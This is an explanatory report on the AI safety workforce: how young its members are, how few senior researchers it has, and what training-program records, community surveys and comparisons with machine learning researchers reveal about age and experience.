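# The youth of the AI safety workforce and the shortage of senior researchers

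## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and what "senior" means

AI safety research is technical or policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make models do what their developers intend, and study their inner workings for signs of trouble. Policy researchers work on laws, technical standards and the public bodies that could enforce them. Others in the field raise and distribute money, run training programs and handle the daily operations of organizations.

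People who hire in AI safety often say that most of its workforce is in its twenties or early thirties, and that few of its researchers are senior. A senior researcher is someone who can choose a research direction and supervise others without close guidance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of public writing on hiring, reports a strong supply of young technical researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them. A young workforce and a shortage of senior researchers don't have to go together. A field of thirty-year-olds might have enough senior researchers if each had spent eight years running projects in it, and a field of fifty-year-olds would have too few if they had all joined within the past year.

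### Where the work happens

The big AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams that are much smaller than the teams that make their models more capable. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated from company staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

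John Teichman of MATS, a large program that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field in late 2025. Teichman found that some safety staff at these companies explore new ideas, while others build those ideas into products, where a fix that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill the product jobs largely with their own engineers, because the work takes skills that people usually build over years in industry. A 40-year-old engineer in such a job may do safety work every day without being on any list of AI safety researchers.

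Outside the companies, nonprofits do much of the work. Some, such as Redwood Research and METR, run experiments on AI models, while others, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, study policy. Many are tiny. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), an earlier MATS study based on 31 interviews, treated organizations with fewer than ten full-time staff as one type of employer and those with ten to thirty as another. The larger organizations had begun to want managers and communicators as well as people to run experiments. At universities, the usual unit is a professor with doctoral students, as at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Governments joined late, Britain with its AI Security Institute and the United States with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few researchers have no employer and live on grants.

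In February 2026, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It thought a 2025 count of 1,100 was probably too low because that count covered only organizations that brand themselves as working on AI safety.

Counting only people at self-described safety organizations affects the workforce's apparent age as well as its size. It leaves out the 40-year-old product engineer, and also a professor who has studied the reliability of machine learning for twenty years without calling it AI safety. These omissions probably make the field look younger and less experienced than the people doing the work are, though nobody has measured by how much.

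### From a handful of people to a few thousand

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study AI and other threats to humanity. For most of the 2000s, these two institutes and some people who argued with them online made up nearly the whole field, so almost anyone with twenty years of experience in it today came from that group.

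AI safety gained a wider public and its first large employers in the 2010s. DeepMind opened in London in 2010, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, OpenAI followed at the end of 2015, and Stuart Russell set up the Berkeley center in 2016. A researcher with ten years in the field must have joined by then, before Anthropic and Redwood Research started in 2021 and before anyone had built a regular training route.

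MATS started in 2021 as a pilot for about five people, whom the organizers picked from an early online course on AI safety. Ryan Kidd took part, joined the staff immediately afterwards and was leading the program's strategy by mid-2022. Kidd, now co-executive director, described this in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. It is hard to imagine such quick promotion in an older profession, where someone would already have held the post.

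OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Seven weeks later, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised 80,000 Hours' estimate from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents, a unit that counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. Money and public attention followed, as did new employers, including the British institute, METR and Apollo Research, all in 2023.

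Hilton's figure sets a rough upper limit on how many people have long experience. Anyone who has worked in AI safety continuously for at least four years was already in the field in January 2023, so they are among those roughly 400 people, some of whom have since left. Only a fraction of that group has ten years of experience, and very few have twenty. The limit is rough because Hilton counted direct work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), while the 2026 estimate uses a broader definition. Some of the apparent growth since 2023 may come from that broader definition.

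### The usual route in

Most newcomers now begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known one. Its small team has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. University student groups do similar work. Those who want technical jobs may go on to a bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches the machine learning engineering needed for safety experiments.

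The next step is a fellowship, a fixed-term and usually funded program in which newcomers do research under a mentor. At MATS, where the median fellow is 27, each cohort (the group that goes through the program together) works for three months. MATS provides housing, an office and a computing budget, while a separate funder pays the fellows through grants, so they are not employees. About three quarters stay for another six or sometimes twelve months. According to Kidd, fellows hope to leave with a piece of finished research and a reference from a mentor whom employers already trust. Teichman's interviewees likewise said that employers hire from fellowships because having worked with someone is more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

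The first job after the fellowship typically involves running experiments on someone else's research agenda, and some people later become research leads who supervise others. The stages before the first job can take less than two years, and no stage requires long experience of any kind. Someone who takes the introductory course at 23 can have a salaried job in the field at 25 and be supervising others before 30.

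It is also unclear whether research fellows count as part of the workforce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, a number of the same order of magnitude as the whole field. Counting them as researchers makes the workforce younger, but excluding them leaves out people who publish papers that the field reads.

The route suits mid-career entrants, meaning people who join after roughly ten or more years of other work, much less well than others. They would have to leave a secure job for a few months of research with no promise of a post at the end, as *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) points out. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who are making a serious effort to get in anyway. Programs for such people have begun to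 appear. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two recent additions: a residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

### Four measures that come apart

Calling a field "young" or "junior" conflates four things that need to be measured separately. For example, a hypothetical 45-year-old engineer who has just taken a first job in AI safety is older but newer to the field than a 29-year-old researcher who joined a safety nonprofit in 2019, straight after a first degree.

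| Measure | What it records | The engineer | The researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Years since birth | 45 | 29 |
| Career stage | How far someone is in working life, in any field | Mid-career, with over twenty years in software | Seven years into a first career |
| Field tenure | Years worked in AI safety, whatever came before | Less than one | Seven |
| Leadership experience | Time spent directing research, supervising people or running an organization | Has managed 30 engineers, has never chosen a research question | Has set a research direction and supervised four juniors, has never run a department |

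The researcher is young but a veteran of the field, having joined well before ChatGPT, while the engineer is experienced but new to AI safety. A survey of age would count the engineer as evidence against a young workforce, but a survey of years in AI safety would group the same person with the latest graduates. Averages would describe neither of them accurately, since an organization made up of the two would have an average age of 37 and an average tenure of under four years.

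Which of the two is senior depends on the job. The 29-year-old is senior by the definition of a senior researcher, but an organization looking for an executive might well prefer the engineer. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026) says that someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a large difference at a leading safety organization, even without much direct experience of AI. It also distinguishes research managers, who support researchers' planning, progress and careers, from researchers, and says that a great research manager often need not be a great researcher.

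Employers rarely tie the word "senior" to a number of years. Teichman's interviewees wanted people who could set a research agenda, work on their own and contribute at once. BlueDot Impact, in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, likewise describes a demand for people who can own and lead work independently, and accepts either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof. When employers do give a number, it can be low. In its October 2026 advertisement *Research Manager*, MATS asks for two to five years in any of several kinds of work, including project management, technical research and mentoring.

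There is some dispute over how quickly experienced professionals from other fields can become useful in AI safety. Several participants in the discussions behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks for most generalist jobs, such as operations and program management, whereas the judgment and outside contacts needed for senior posts take years or decades to acquire. If so, time in the field matters far less for these posts than career experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees that organizations can hire outsiders for finance and legal work, but reports that people who manage programs or talent usually need to know the field already, and that even a junior job recruiting and training people for the field requires a deep understanding of it and a broad network.

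Both views concern generalists. The weeks-long estimate looks too short for research, because Teichman's interviewees found research taste the hardest skill to teach. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and give up on poor ones without constant guidance. The engineer might bring some of it from earlier work, but twenty years of shipping software does not guarantee it.

### No census of the field

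Nobody has a list of everyone who works in AI safety, let alone one with ages and job histories. In the spring of 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* could find no good estimate of the number of people in the field more recent than one from 2023. 80,000 Hours ran a form called *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risks*, but it was open to anyone who wanted to contribute, employed in the field or not, and its purpose was to pass names to more than 100 potential employers and co-founders. It required only a name, an email address and a résumé or LinkedIn profile. A form like that attracts people who want a new job, and a settled research director of 50 has little reason to fill it in.

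Larger workforces are easier to measure from job data. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied the people who build AI systems in the United States by training a classifier to recognize the relevant jobs and running it on postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It found about 1.6 million relevant postings, then estimated the size of the workforce from a separate set of employee profiles. This method suits AI safety poorly because the field has a few thousand people in several countries, and many of them have job titles that don't mention safety.

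Much of the public evidence also comes from very few people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking, and its author had been around the field for only four months. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* began as a conversation with Kidd, though 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders say similar things. Their agreement that senior people are scarce therefore partly reflects the view of one well-placed observer, whose organization also recruits and trains junior people.

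Every figure on the age or experience of the workforce therefore comes from a partial sample. Programs publish the ages of the people they admit, which leaves out anyone who entered the field another way. Community surveys cover only people who read the relevant forums and choose to respond. Staff pages list names and job titles but rarely ages.

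## Ages and career stages in training programs

Training programs have much better data on their participants than anyone has on the AI safety workforce as a whole, because every participant has filled in an application. The programs mostly report participants' degrees and previous jobs. They occasionally mention ages, usually in passing.

### The median MATS fellow is 27

Half of the fellows are 27 or younger, according to Kidd, who gave the figure on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 when the host asked whether people straight out of college stood a chance. Kidd compared the spread of ages to a log-normal distribution, in which most values cluster near the low end and a few are much higher. The oldest fellow in the latest cohort was about 55 or 60. About 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already had a PhD.

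Kidd gave rounded figures in conversation, and some are more reliable than others. The uncertainty about whether the oldest fellow was 55 or 60 matters little. The youngest age Kidd gave, 18, may not be that of an actual fellow, because Kidd explained it by saying that MATS can't take minors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* also states that applicants must be 18 before the program starts.

The median is the most useful of these numbers because a few much older fellows hardly affect it. In a cohort of 100, replacing one 27-year-old with a 58-year-old would raise the average age by almost four months but would probably leave the median unchanged. However, the median doesn't show how many older fellows there are. A cohort with a median age of 27 could include two people over 40 or twenty, and twenty in every cohort would noticeably increase the supply of experienced people over a few years.

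The median age of 27 also covers only fellows. MATS has worked with more than 100 mentors since late 2021, from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's guide for applicants to its summer 2026 program. Many of the field's senior researchers have therefore been part of MATS without being counted in the median.

### What degrees add, and what they hide

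MATS's written reports describe fellows by education. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that 28% of the 63 fellows had a PhD or were working toward one, including 10% who had already finished. Another 30% had a master's degree or were working toward one, 38% were at bachelor's level, and 3% had no college education.

Students made up 48% of the cohort. If about 18% were doctoral students, then roughly 30% were studying for a bachelor's or master's degree, and most of those were presumably in their early or mid-twenties. When MATS asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the program, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside AI safety, and 13% said they would have taken classes.

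Mentors at MATS also assessed what 56 of the fellows could do next. They thought that 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and only 16%, or nine people, could found a new AI safety research organization. Founding an organization requires choosing a direction and leading other people, so nine is probably the best available estimate of how many in the cohort were close to being senior researchers. It may be too high, because mentors had largely picked their own fellows.

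The fellows' ratings of their own progress show a similar gap. On a ten-point scale, they thought they had gained 1.93 points on average in breadth of knowledge but only 1.35 in research taste, the skill that Teichman's interviewees found hardest to teach.

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people responded, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD.

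These shares add up to 100%, so they include no one without a bachelor's degree, a group Kidd put at 20%. Much of the difference is probably due to time, since an undergraduate who was a fellow in 2022 could have graduated by 2024, and a doctoral student could have finished a PhD. Missing answers may also matter, because more than half of the alumni did not respond, and recent cohorts may include more undergraduates than the early ones did. The gap in PhDs, between 15% and 20%, is less puzzling because it amounts to about four people among the 72 who answered.

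The survey gives more detail about career stage. Most respondents had stayed in the field, but many had not yet settled into a job there. When surveyed, they had been out of the program for between several months and about two years. 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, two branches of technical AI safety, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Some described themselves as doctoral students, and 39% said that job recommendations would help them.

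Degrees are a weak guide to age. A PhD implies a rough minimum, since few people finish one before their mid-twenties, but no maximum. A bachelor's degree narrows the range even less, because it may be the highest qualification of both a graduate of 22 and an engineer of 50. The fellows without degrees are also a mixed group. Kidd first called them undergraduates, then added that some might be very good engineers who had never applied to university.

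Applicants' degrees also appear to have changed. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned page of statistics, includes a table in which the share of applicants at doctoral level rises from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in cohort 9.0, while the share at bachelor's level falls from 44% to 35%. However, the commentary below the table describes the opposite trend. For cohort 10.0, which ran in the summer of 2026, the listed shares add up to only 75%, so the apparent drop in doctoral applicants to 8% is probably a data error. If the earlier columns are right, MATS applicants were becoming more highly educated before 2026, though not necessarily older.

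### Five cohorts of ARENA

ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp, brings about 30 people at a time to London for four or five weeks. It publishes a report on each cohort, so readers can follow its participants over almost two years.

| Version | Dates | Participants | Had or were pursuing a PhD | Experience as software engineers | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 33 | 4 | 10 with more than four years | — |
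| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 | 11 | 5 with more than one year | Narrower range than 6.0 |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 | 7 | 6 with more than one year | 18 to 53 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 | 7 | 7 with at least one year | Vast majority from mid-twenties to early thirties |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | 26 | 12 | 4 with more than one year | Broadly similar to 7.0 |

The autumn 2024 cohort leaned toward industry. According to ARENA, ten of its 33 members had spent more than four years as software engineers at top companies. For 55% of the cohort, the highest degree was a bachelor's. Judged by degrees, it was the most junior of the five cohorts, but it may well have had the most work experience.

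By the following spring, doctoral students and PhDs outnumbered experienced engineers 11 to 5. ARENA said that the change was unplanned and may have happened because its selection process gave a lot of weight to applicants' earlier engagement with AI safety. In the same report, ARENA said that it had chosen more experienced participants on average, presumably meaning experience in research or AI safety, since the number of engineers had fallen.

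Participants in version 6.0 of ARENA ranged from an 18-year-old university student to a 53-year-old who had worked in software development, management consulting and academia. Four were undergraduates, compared with one in version 5.0. ARENA reported that undergraduates had done exceptionally well in selection that round, and that over several rounds it had seen a growing number of young applicants with impressive technical skills. But version 7.0 had only one undergraduate, and the vast majority of its participants were in their mid-twenties to early thirties.

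ARENA 7.0 and 8.0 are the best versions to compare because the organizers commented on age both times. The share of participants who had or were pursuing a PhD rose from 24% to 46%, and ARENA called the later cohort its most academically senior so far, but it described the ages as broadly similar. That would make sense if doctoral students in their late twenties had replaced engineers of about the same age.

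ARENA's age range has varied between versions, and version 6.0 spanned 35 years. But a range depends only on the youngest and oldest participants, so a single 53-year-old in a group of 27 can widen it a lot without making the group much older. The cohorts are also all small, and the increase in doctoral participants between versions 7.0 and 8.0 was five people.

ARENA said that a large proportion of the participants in version 7.0 were mid-career software engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. These engineers were changing careers, but few of them can have had the ten years of earlier work that make someone a mid-career entrant. Only seven of the 29 participants had at least a year of experience as software engineers, and almost everyone was in their early thirties or younger. Someone who started work at 22 and is now 31 has at most nine years of experience.

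Although version 8.0 of ARENA had many doctoral researchers, its participants started with less confidence in the course's subjects than those in version 7.0. Many came from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Before the course, participants rated their skill in reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, at 3.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.0 in version 7.0. Their average for testing language models was 3.7, compared with 4.5. ARENA suspected that doctoral researchers from outside the field were especially aware of what they had yet to learn, and self-ratings do reflect modesty as well as skill. But people who had spent years researching particles or disease would also have had little practice with either subject.

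### Longer careers on a policy track

MATS grew out of technical research, though it has a policy track, and ARENA is entirely technical. People who work on policy may well have different backgrounds, because they can first build careers in law or government. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, a web page with short biographies of 24 fellows but no ages, gives some idea of the difference. The ERA fellowship has tracks in technical AI safety, technical governance (technical research that helps governments and others check what AI developers do) and AI governance (law and policy).

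Fifteen of them were on the two technical tracks, and five of those were still undergraduates or master's students. The others included people with doctorates and a few who had worked as engineers in industry. Nobody on these tracks mentioned having ten years of work experience.

The nine fellows on the AI governance track varied much more in experience. One had worked for more than 15 years in universities, international bodies and journalism, including almost a decade at the United Nations Development Programme. Another had spent ten years at Google. A third had been an AI adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and founded a nonprofit, and a fourth had worked in corporate law and criminal prosecution. But the track also included a doctoral student and someone who had graduated from university in 2025.

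So at least two of the nine had ten or more years of work experience, and the adviser and the lawyer probably did too. Most of these four must be well past 30. They would be senior staff in many workplaces, but long careers in development or law don't by themselves show that they could direct AI safety research.

Nine people from one summer are too few to estimate a typical age for policy fellows. Biographies are also written to impress, so a fellow with a long career is more likely to mention its length than one with a short one. Even so, the contrast with ERA's technical tracks is large enough that applying MATS's median age of 27 to people who work on AI policy is risky.

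### From age at entry to the age of the workforce

All these programs mainly serve people entering the field. MATS describes itself as a program for researchers entering AI safety, and it currently accepts applications from people with no experience in the field. Its fellows' ages are therefore close to the age at which people enter the field. Estimating the age of the workforce would require adding the years people have spent in the field since then. For example, someone who joined MATS's first full cohort at 27, in the winter of 2021–22, is now about 32.

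For that reason alone, the workforce should be older than the fellows. How much older depends on how many people joined recently and how long they stay. People who never took part in a program, such as professors and company engineers, probably widen the gap. A median of 27 is therefore a likely lower limit for the workforce's median age rather than an estimate of it.

It could still be too high if employers mostly turned down the older fellows and hired the younger ones. Kidd said that 80% of the program's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, counting some independent researchers who live on grants, but did not break that figure down by age. Employers prefer experience, so they are unlikely to have favored the youngest.

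Kidd's figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of the workforce came through MATS. Eighty percent of 446 is about 357 people. If the whole field has 3,000 to 4,000 people, which would fit 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand, MATS alumni make up around a tenth of it. They matter more in technical research, where MATS concentrates. When MATS ran its winter 2023–24 program, it estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a cohort of some 60 fellows was equal to 12% of that workforce.

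Combining the records of several programs would not solve the problem, because the same people appear in more than one. One ERA fellow in the summer of 2026 had already completed MATS and another fellowship, and another ERA fellow had attended ARENA. A combined list would count someone twice if they attended the ARENA bootcamp at 25 and the MATS fellowship at 26.

Some participants in training programs are not new to AI safety. Eight of the 26 people in ARENA 8.0 came from AI safety work or fellowships, and six had secured full-time jobs in the field before the course began. ARENA 5.0 included eight alignment researchers who came to improve their machine learning skills. The ages the course recorded for them are their ages partway into their AI safety careers.

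In its advice to applicants, MATS says that it welcomes everyone from undergraduates to senior researchers and policymakers, but it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants. According to unsigned statistics on its applicants, MATS based half of the score for experimental research in 2026 on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. If an applicant's experience was distant from the research they wanted to do, MATS multiplied their research skills score by 0.6, so someone with otherwise perfect marks would get 0.8 instead of 1. Age was not part of the formula, but hardly anyone could have spent twenty years in AI safety, so applicants with long research careers are more likely to have worked in distant fields and to lose points for it.

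## Ages and years of involvement in community surveys

Surveys can reach people whom program records miss, such as a professor who never needed a fellowship or a former fellow five years into a job. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does some alignment research, ran the most useful survey on age in early 2024. It questioned both alignment researchers and effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money, and many alignment researchers belong to it.

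### AE Studio's two samples

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two websites: LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, where effective altruists discuss their work. Its invitation to researchers, *Survey for alignment researchers*, described the questionnaire as short and anonymous. For each eligible response, the company gave $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice. Alignment researchers were eligible if they had grant funding at the time, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio stopped the donations on March 9, when it thought it had enough responses.

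AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers responses from about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30. About 40% of the alignment researchers had spent two or more years in their field, compared with roughly 65% of the effective altruists. Even so, 18% of the alignment researchers said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization.

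These shares amount to about 50 people with at least two years in the field and 22 leaders. AE Studio later added that about 75% of the alignment sample had been doing the work for more than a year, so roughly a quarter were in their first year and another third in their second. If all 22 leaders had at least two years of experience, they would make up nearly half of the people who did. Either people in alignment rise to leadership very quickly, or leaders were especially likely to answer, or many of the organizations were tiny. The director of a nonprofit with 60 staff and someone who ran a project with one colleague could both claim to lead an organization.

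"Most under 30" is also vague. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, call the same sample "mainly under 30," which could mean 55% or 80%. They don't report leadership by age either, so the 22 leaders may have been mostly the older respondents or as young as everyone else.

AE Studio released the anonymized answers in a public repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, and built a tool for splitting them into groups. One user found that about 55% of the alignment researchers who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. AE Studio reported that roughly two thirds of the whole sample supported pausing or slowing development. If all three figures are about right, only around 40% of the respondents had published a paper. Small rounding errors in the percentages could easily shift that estimate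 by ten points or more, but it suggests that many respondents were early in their research careers.

### The dispute over who answered

One LessWrong reader started the survey but gave up, finding it long and full of compulsory questions. The reader thought many people would be reluctant to answer candidly for a little-known company, and guessed that those who finished would value their time less and be less involved in the field. They would tend to be junior and often not fully employed in alignment, and the "leaders" among them would tend to run small, poorly funded or informal organizations. The reader had not seen any data on this and admitted the guess could be wrong.

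One commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* had heard about the survey in a chat group of AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers work on research projects in teams. The camp was short of money, so the commenter wanted to earn it the $40 donation, but was unsure whether they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher.

AE Studio answered that only seven of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp. The donation records look less reassuring, because 37 of the 93 researchers who earned a donation gave it to AI Safety Camp and 26 gave it to MATS. Two thirds therefore chose a program that trains newcomers. People can support a program they never attended, though, and the camp's appeal for money probably explains some of its popularity.

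AE Studio replied to the objection on LessWrong with a list of respondents' employers. It contains 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, and much smaller ones such as aintelope and Formalizing Boundaries. AE Studio also pointed out that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work. As for busy people, the survey took about 15 minutes, so the $40 donation was equivalent to $160 an hour, roughly the hourly pay of someone who earns $330,000 a year.

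The reply answers part of the objection. Most respondents evidently did work in the field, and some worked at its leading organizations. But a single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list, so the list doesn't show how many respondents came from Anthropic and how many from AI Safety Camp. Respondents could also choose not to name their employer. Someone who has worked in alignment for more than a year may still be junior, and a $40 donation to charity may not persuade a busy research director to spend 15 minutes on a survey.

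The sample was at least large for the field. MATS had estimated that winter that about 500 people did technical AI safety research, so 125 of them would be a quarter. The other three quarters probably included a higher share of established staff at companies and universities, in which case the technical workforce in 2024 was somewhat older and more experienced than AE Studio's respondents.

Surveys that reach safety researchers through training programs share this weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including about ten safety researchers. Most of those ten came through the ERA fellowship, because Field sent the survey to its participants. Field could reach the other experts through lists of conference authors, but the most convenient list of safety researchers was a list of fellows.

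### How old the forums' readers are

The EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities runs every year or two, is much larger than AE Studio's. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, with an average age of 32.4. The median age rose from 25 in 2014 to 27 in 2020 and 31 in 2024. The faster rise after 2020 may be partly because the same people kept answering and few younger ones joined them. People have also been discovering effective altruism later in life, with an average age of about 25 for those who joined in the early years and about 28 for recent joiners. The number of respondents fell by around 40% between 2022 and 2024, and a smaller share of them were students, which would also push the median up.

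These results support what AE Studio found about effective altruists, since a median age of 31 puts at least half of them above 30. The agreement carries some weight because the two organizations disagreed about other results. Rethink Priorities objected that in its own, larger samples, the most committed effective altruists gave AI risk a higher priority than AE Studio's figures implied. Even if AE Studio's sample misrepresented people's opinions, it could still have got their ages about right.

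The EA Survey reports ages for effective altruists in general, but not separately for people who work on AI safety. Only 28.7% of respondents said their main way of doing good was working full time on an important cause, and that group includes people working on global health and animal welfare. Another 26.5% mainly donated money. Full-time AI safety staff were probably a small minority of the respondents, whose median age was 31.

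LessWrong's readers are slightly younger. In one LessWrong census, 552 people gave their ages, and the median was 29. Just over half were under 30, including 47 teenagers or children, while 14% were 40 or older. Most LessWrong readers do not work in AI safety, and some are still at school while others are in their sixties. The census is therefore not a survey of the field, even though its ages are close to what people usually say about AI safety researchers.

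The average age also depends heavily on which website is surveyed. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a similar audience, had an average age of 37.6 in 2025, according to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, seven years above the average in the LessWrong census. This comparison treats the two readerships as roughly interchangeable for describing the community around them, which is clearly wrong for age. The blog's median age was 40, higher than its average, probably because the public data in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) round ages to the nearest ten years.

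A forum's readers could be younger or older than the staff of AI safety organizations. Students who hope to enter the field lower the average age, while people with long careers in software or medicine who follow the debate as a hobby raise it. The surveys also miss some of the staff, since civil servants and product engineers may have no reason to visit either forum. Asking readers about their jobs would help separate staff from other readers, but it would not reach staff who don't visit the forums.

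### Newer surveys of experience

Two more recent surveys recorded experience rather than age. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies harms such as biased decisions about hiring or medical care. The respondents had 4.4 years of research experience on average. Bo and colleagues also asked about their education, employer, role and country.

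Their respondents had been doing research for longer than AE Studio's had been in alignment. They averaged 4.4 years of experience, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) of 2.7 years. Given those figures, and assuming that they answered in whole years, at most about 38% can have had less than two years of experience, compared with about 60% of AE Studio's sample.

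Much of the difference probably comes from how Bo and colleagues recruited respondents. They mostly contacted people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and met a minimum standard, such as having published a paper or holding a senior position. About 71% of the respondents worked or studied at universities. A survey like this will miss a 24-year-old who recently left a fellowship and has not published anything, but AE Studio's posts could attract such a person.

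Bo and colleagues present the answers as years of research on AI safety and ethics, but the question was about research on "AI or AI-related topics." Someone who had spent seven years on image recognition and one on safety could reasonably have answered eight, which would overstate their years in safety research. The figure can also understate experience, because the highest possible answer was "10+" and a professor with 25 years of experience would have counted as having about ten.

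Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 of the respondents and listed each one's years of experience. The six technical researchers had a median of two years, and only one had more than three. All four governance researchers had at least six. Both groups are very small, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in the survey's subject, research on human participants. But the pattern matches the biographies of ERA's fellows, among whom people on the policy track had the longest careers.

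The experts on AI reliability and security in *Expert Survey* (2025) appear even more experienced. They most often reported having worked in their main area of expertise for five to ten years, followed by three to five years, more than ten, and, least often, under three. About half were academics, and over a quarter did research in industry.

This is consistent with AE Studio's finding that most alignment researchers had joined the field within the past two years, because the question measured something closer to career stage than to time in the field. The experts' main areas were mostly machine learning and computer science, and some may have worked in those areas for years before turning to safety.

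### Compared with other AI researchers

The youth of the AI safety workforce is notable only if people who do similar work are older. Most technical AI safety researchers use machine learning methods, so machine learning researchers are the most natural comparison. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main conferences. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI practitioners, a broader group that includes data scientists, software engineers, managers and entrepreneurs as well as researchers.

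| Group | Date of figures | Age | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | Early 2024 | Most under 30 | 40% had two or more years in alignment |
| Machine learning researchers (Gates's interviews) | Early 2022 | Estimated median of 30 | Median of six years since starting a PhD |
| Conference and journal authors (Dreksler and colleagues) | May 2024 | 8.7% were 18–25, 59.5% were 26–35 and 20.5% were 36–45 | Had published a paper in 2022 |
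| AI practitioners (*Method, Mind, and Morality*) | 2021 | Mean of 41 | Median of five years in AI |

The ages from Gates's interviews are estimates, calculated by adding 22 to the number of years since each person's first degree. This method underestimates the age of anyone who finished that degree after 22. The estimated ages ranged from 19 to 56. Many of the 97 interviewees were at the start of their careers, and 38 were doctoral students.

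Dreksler and colleagues asked for age groups, so the median age can only be estimated. If ages were spread evenly within each group, the median would be about 33, and around a third of the authors would be under 30. More than half of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed in the same spring were under 30, so they seem to have been younger than the authors.

Part of that gap comes from how Dreksler and colleagues built their sample. Everyone in it had published in 2022, well over a year before answering, which ruled out most new doctoral students. AE Studio had no such requirement, and about a quarter of its respondents had been in alignment for no more than a year. Only 6.2% of the published authors who received the invitation took part, and it is hard to know whether older or younger ones were more likely to do so. A fairer comparison, between published authors in both fields, would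 probably show a smaller age difference.

Gates's median age of 30 is a better guide to machine learning as a whole because the sample includes more people who are still in training. Technical AI safety researchers look only slightly young by comparison, perhaps by a few years. Even the median MATS fellow, who is just entering the field, is 27, only three years younger than Gates's median.

The difference in experience may be larger. Half of Gates's interviewees who had begun a PhD had done so at least six years earlier, whereas most of AE Studio's respondents had spent less than two years in alignment. These measures are not quite the same, since some of the alignment researchers must have done other research first. But AE Studio's respondents seem to have noticed a gap. According to AE Studio's language-model summary of their written comments, alignment researchers thought others saw them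 as less experienced than typical machine learning researchers.

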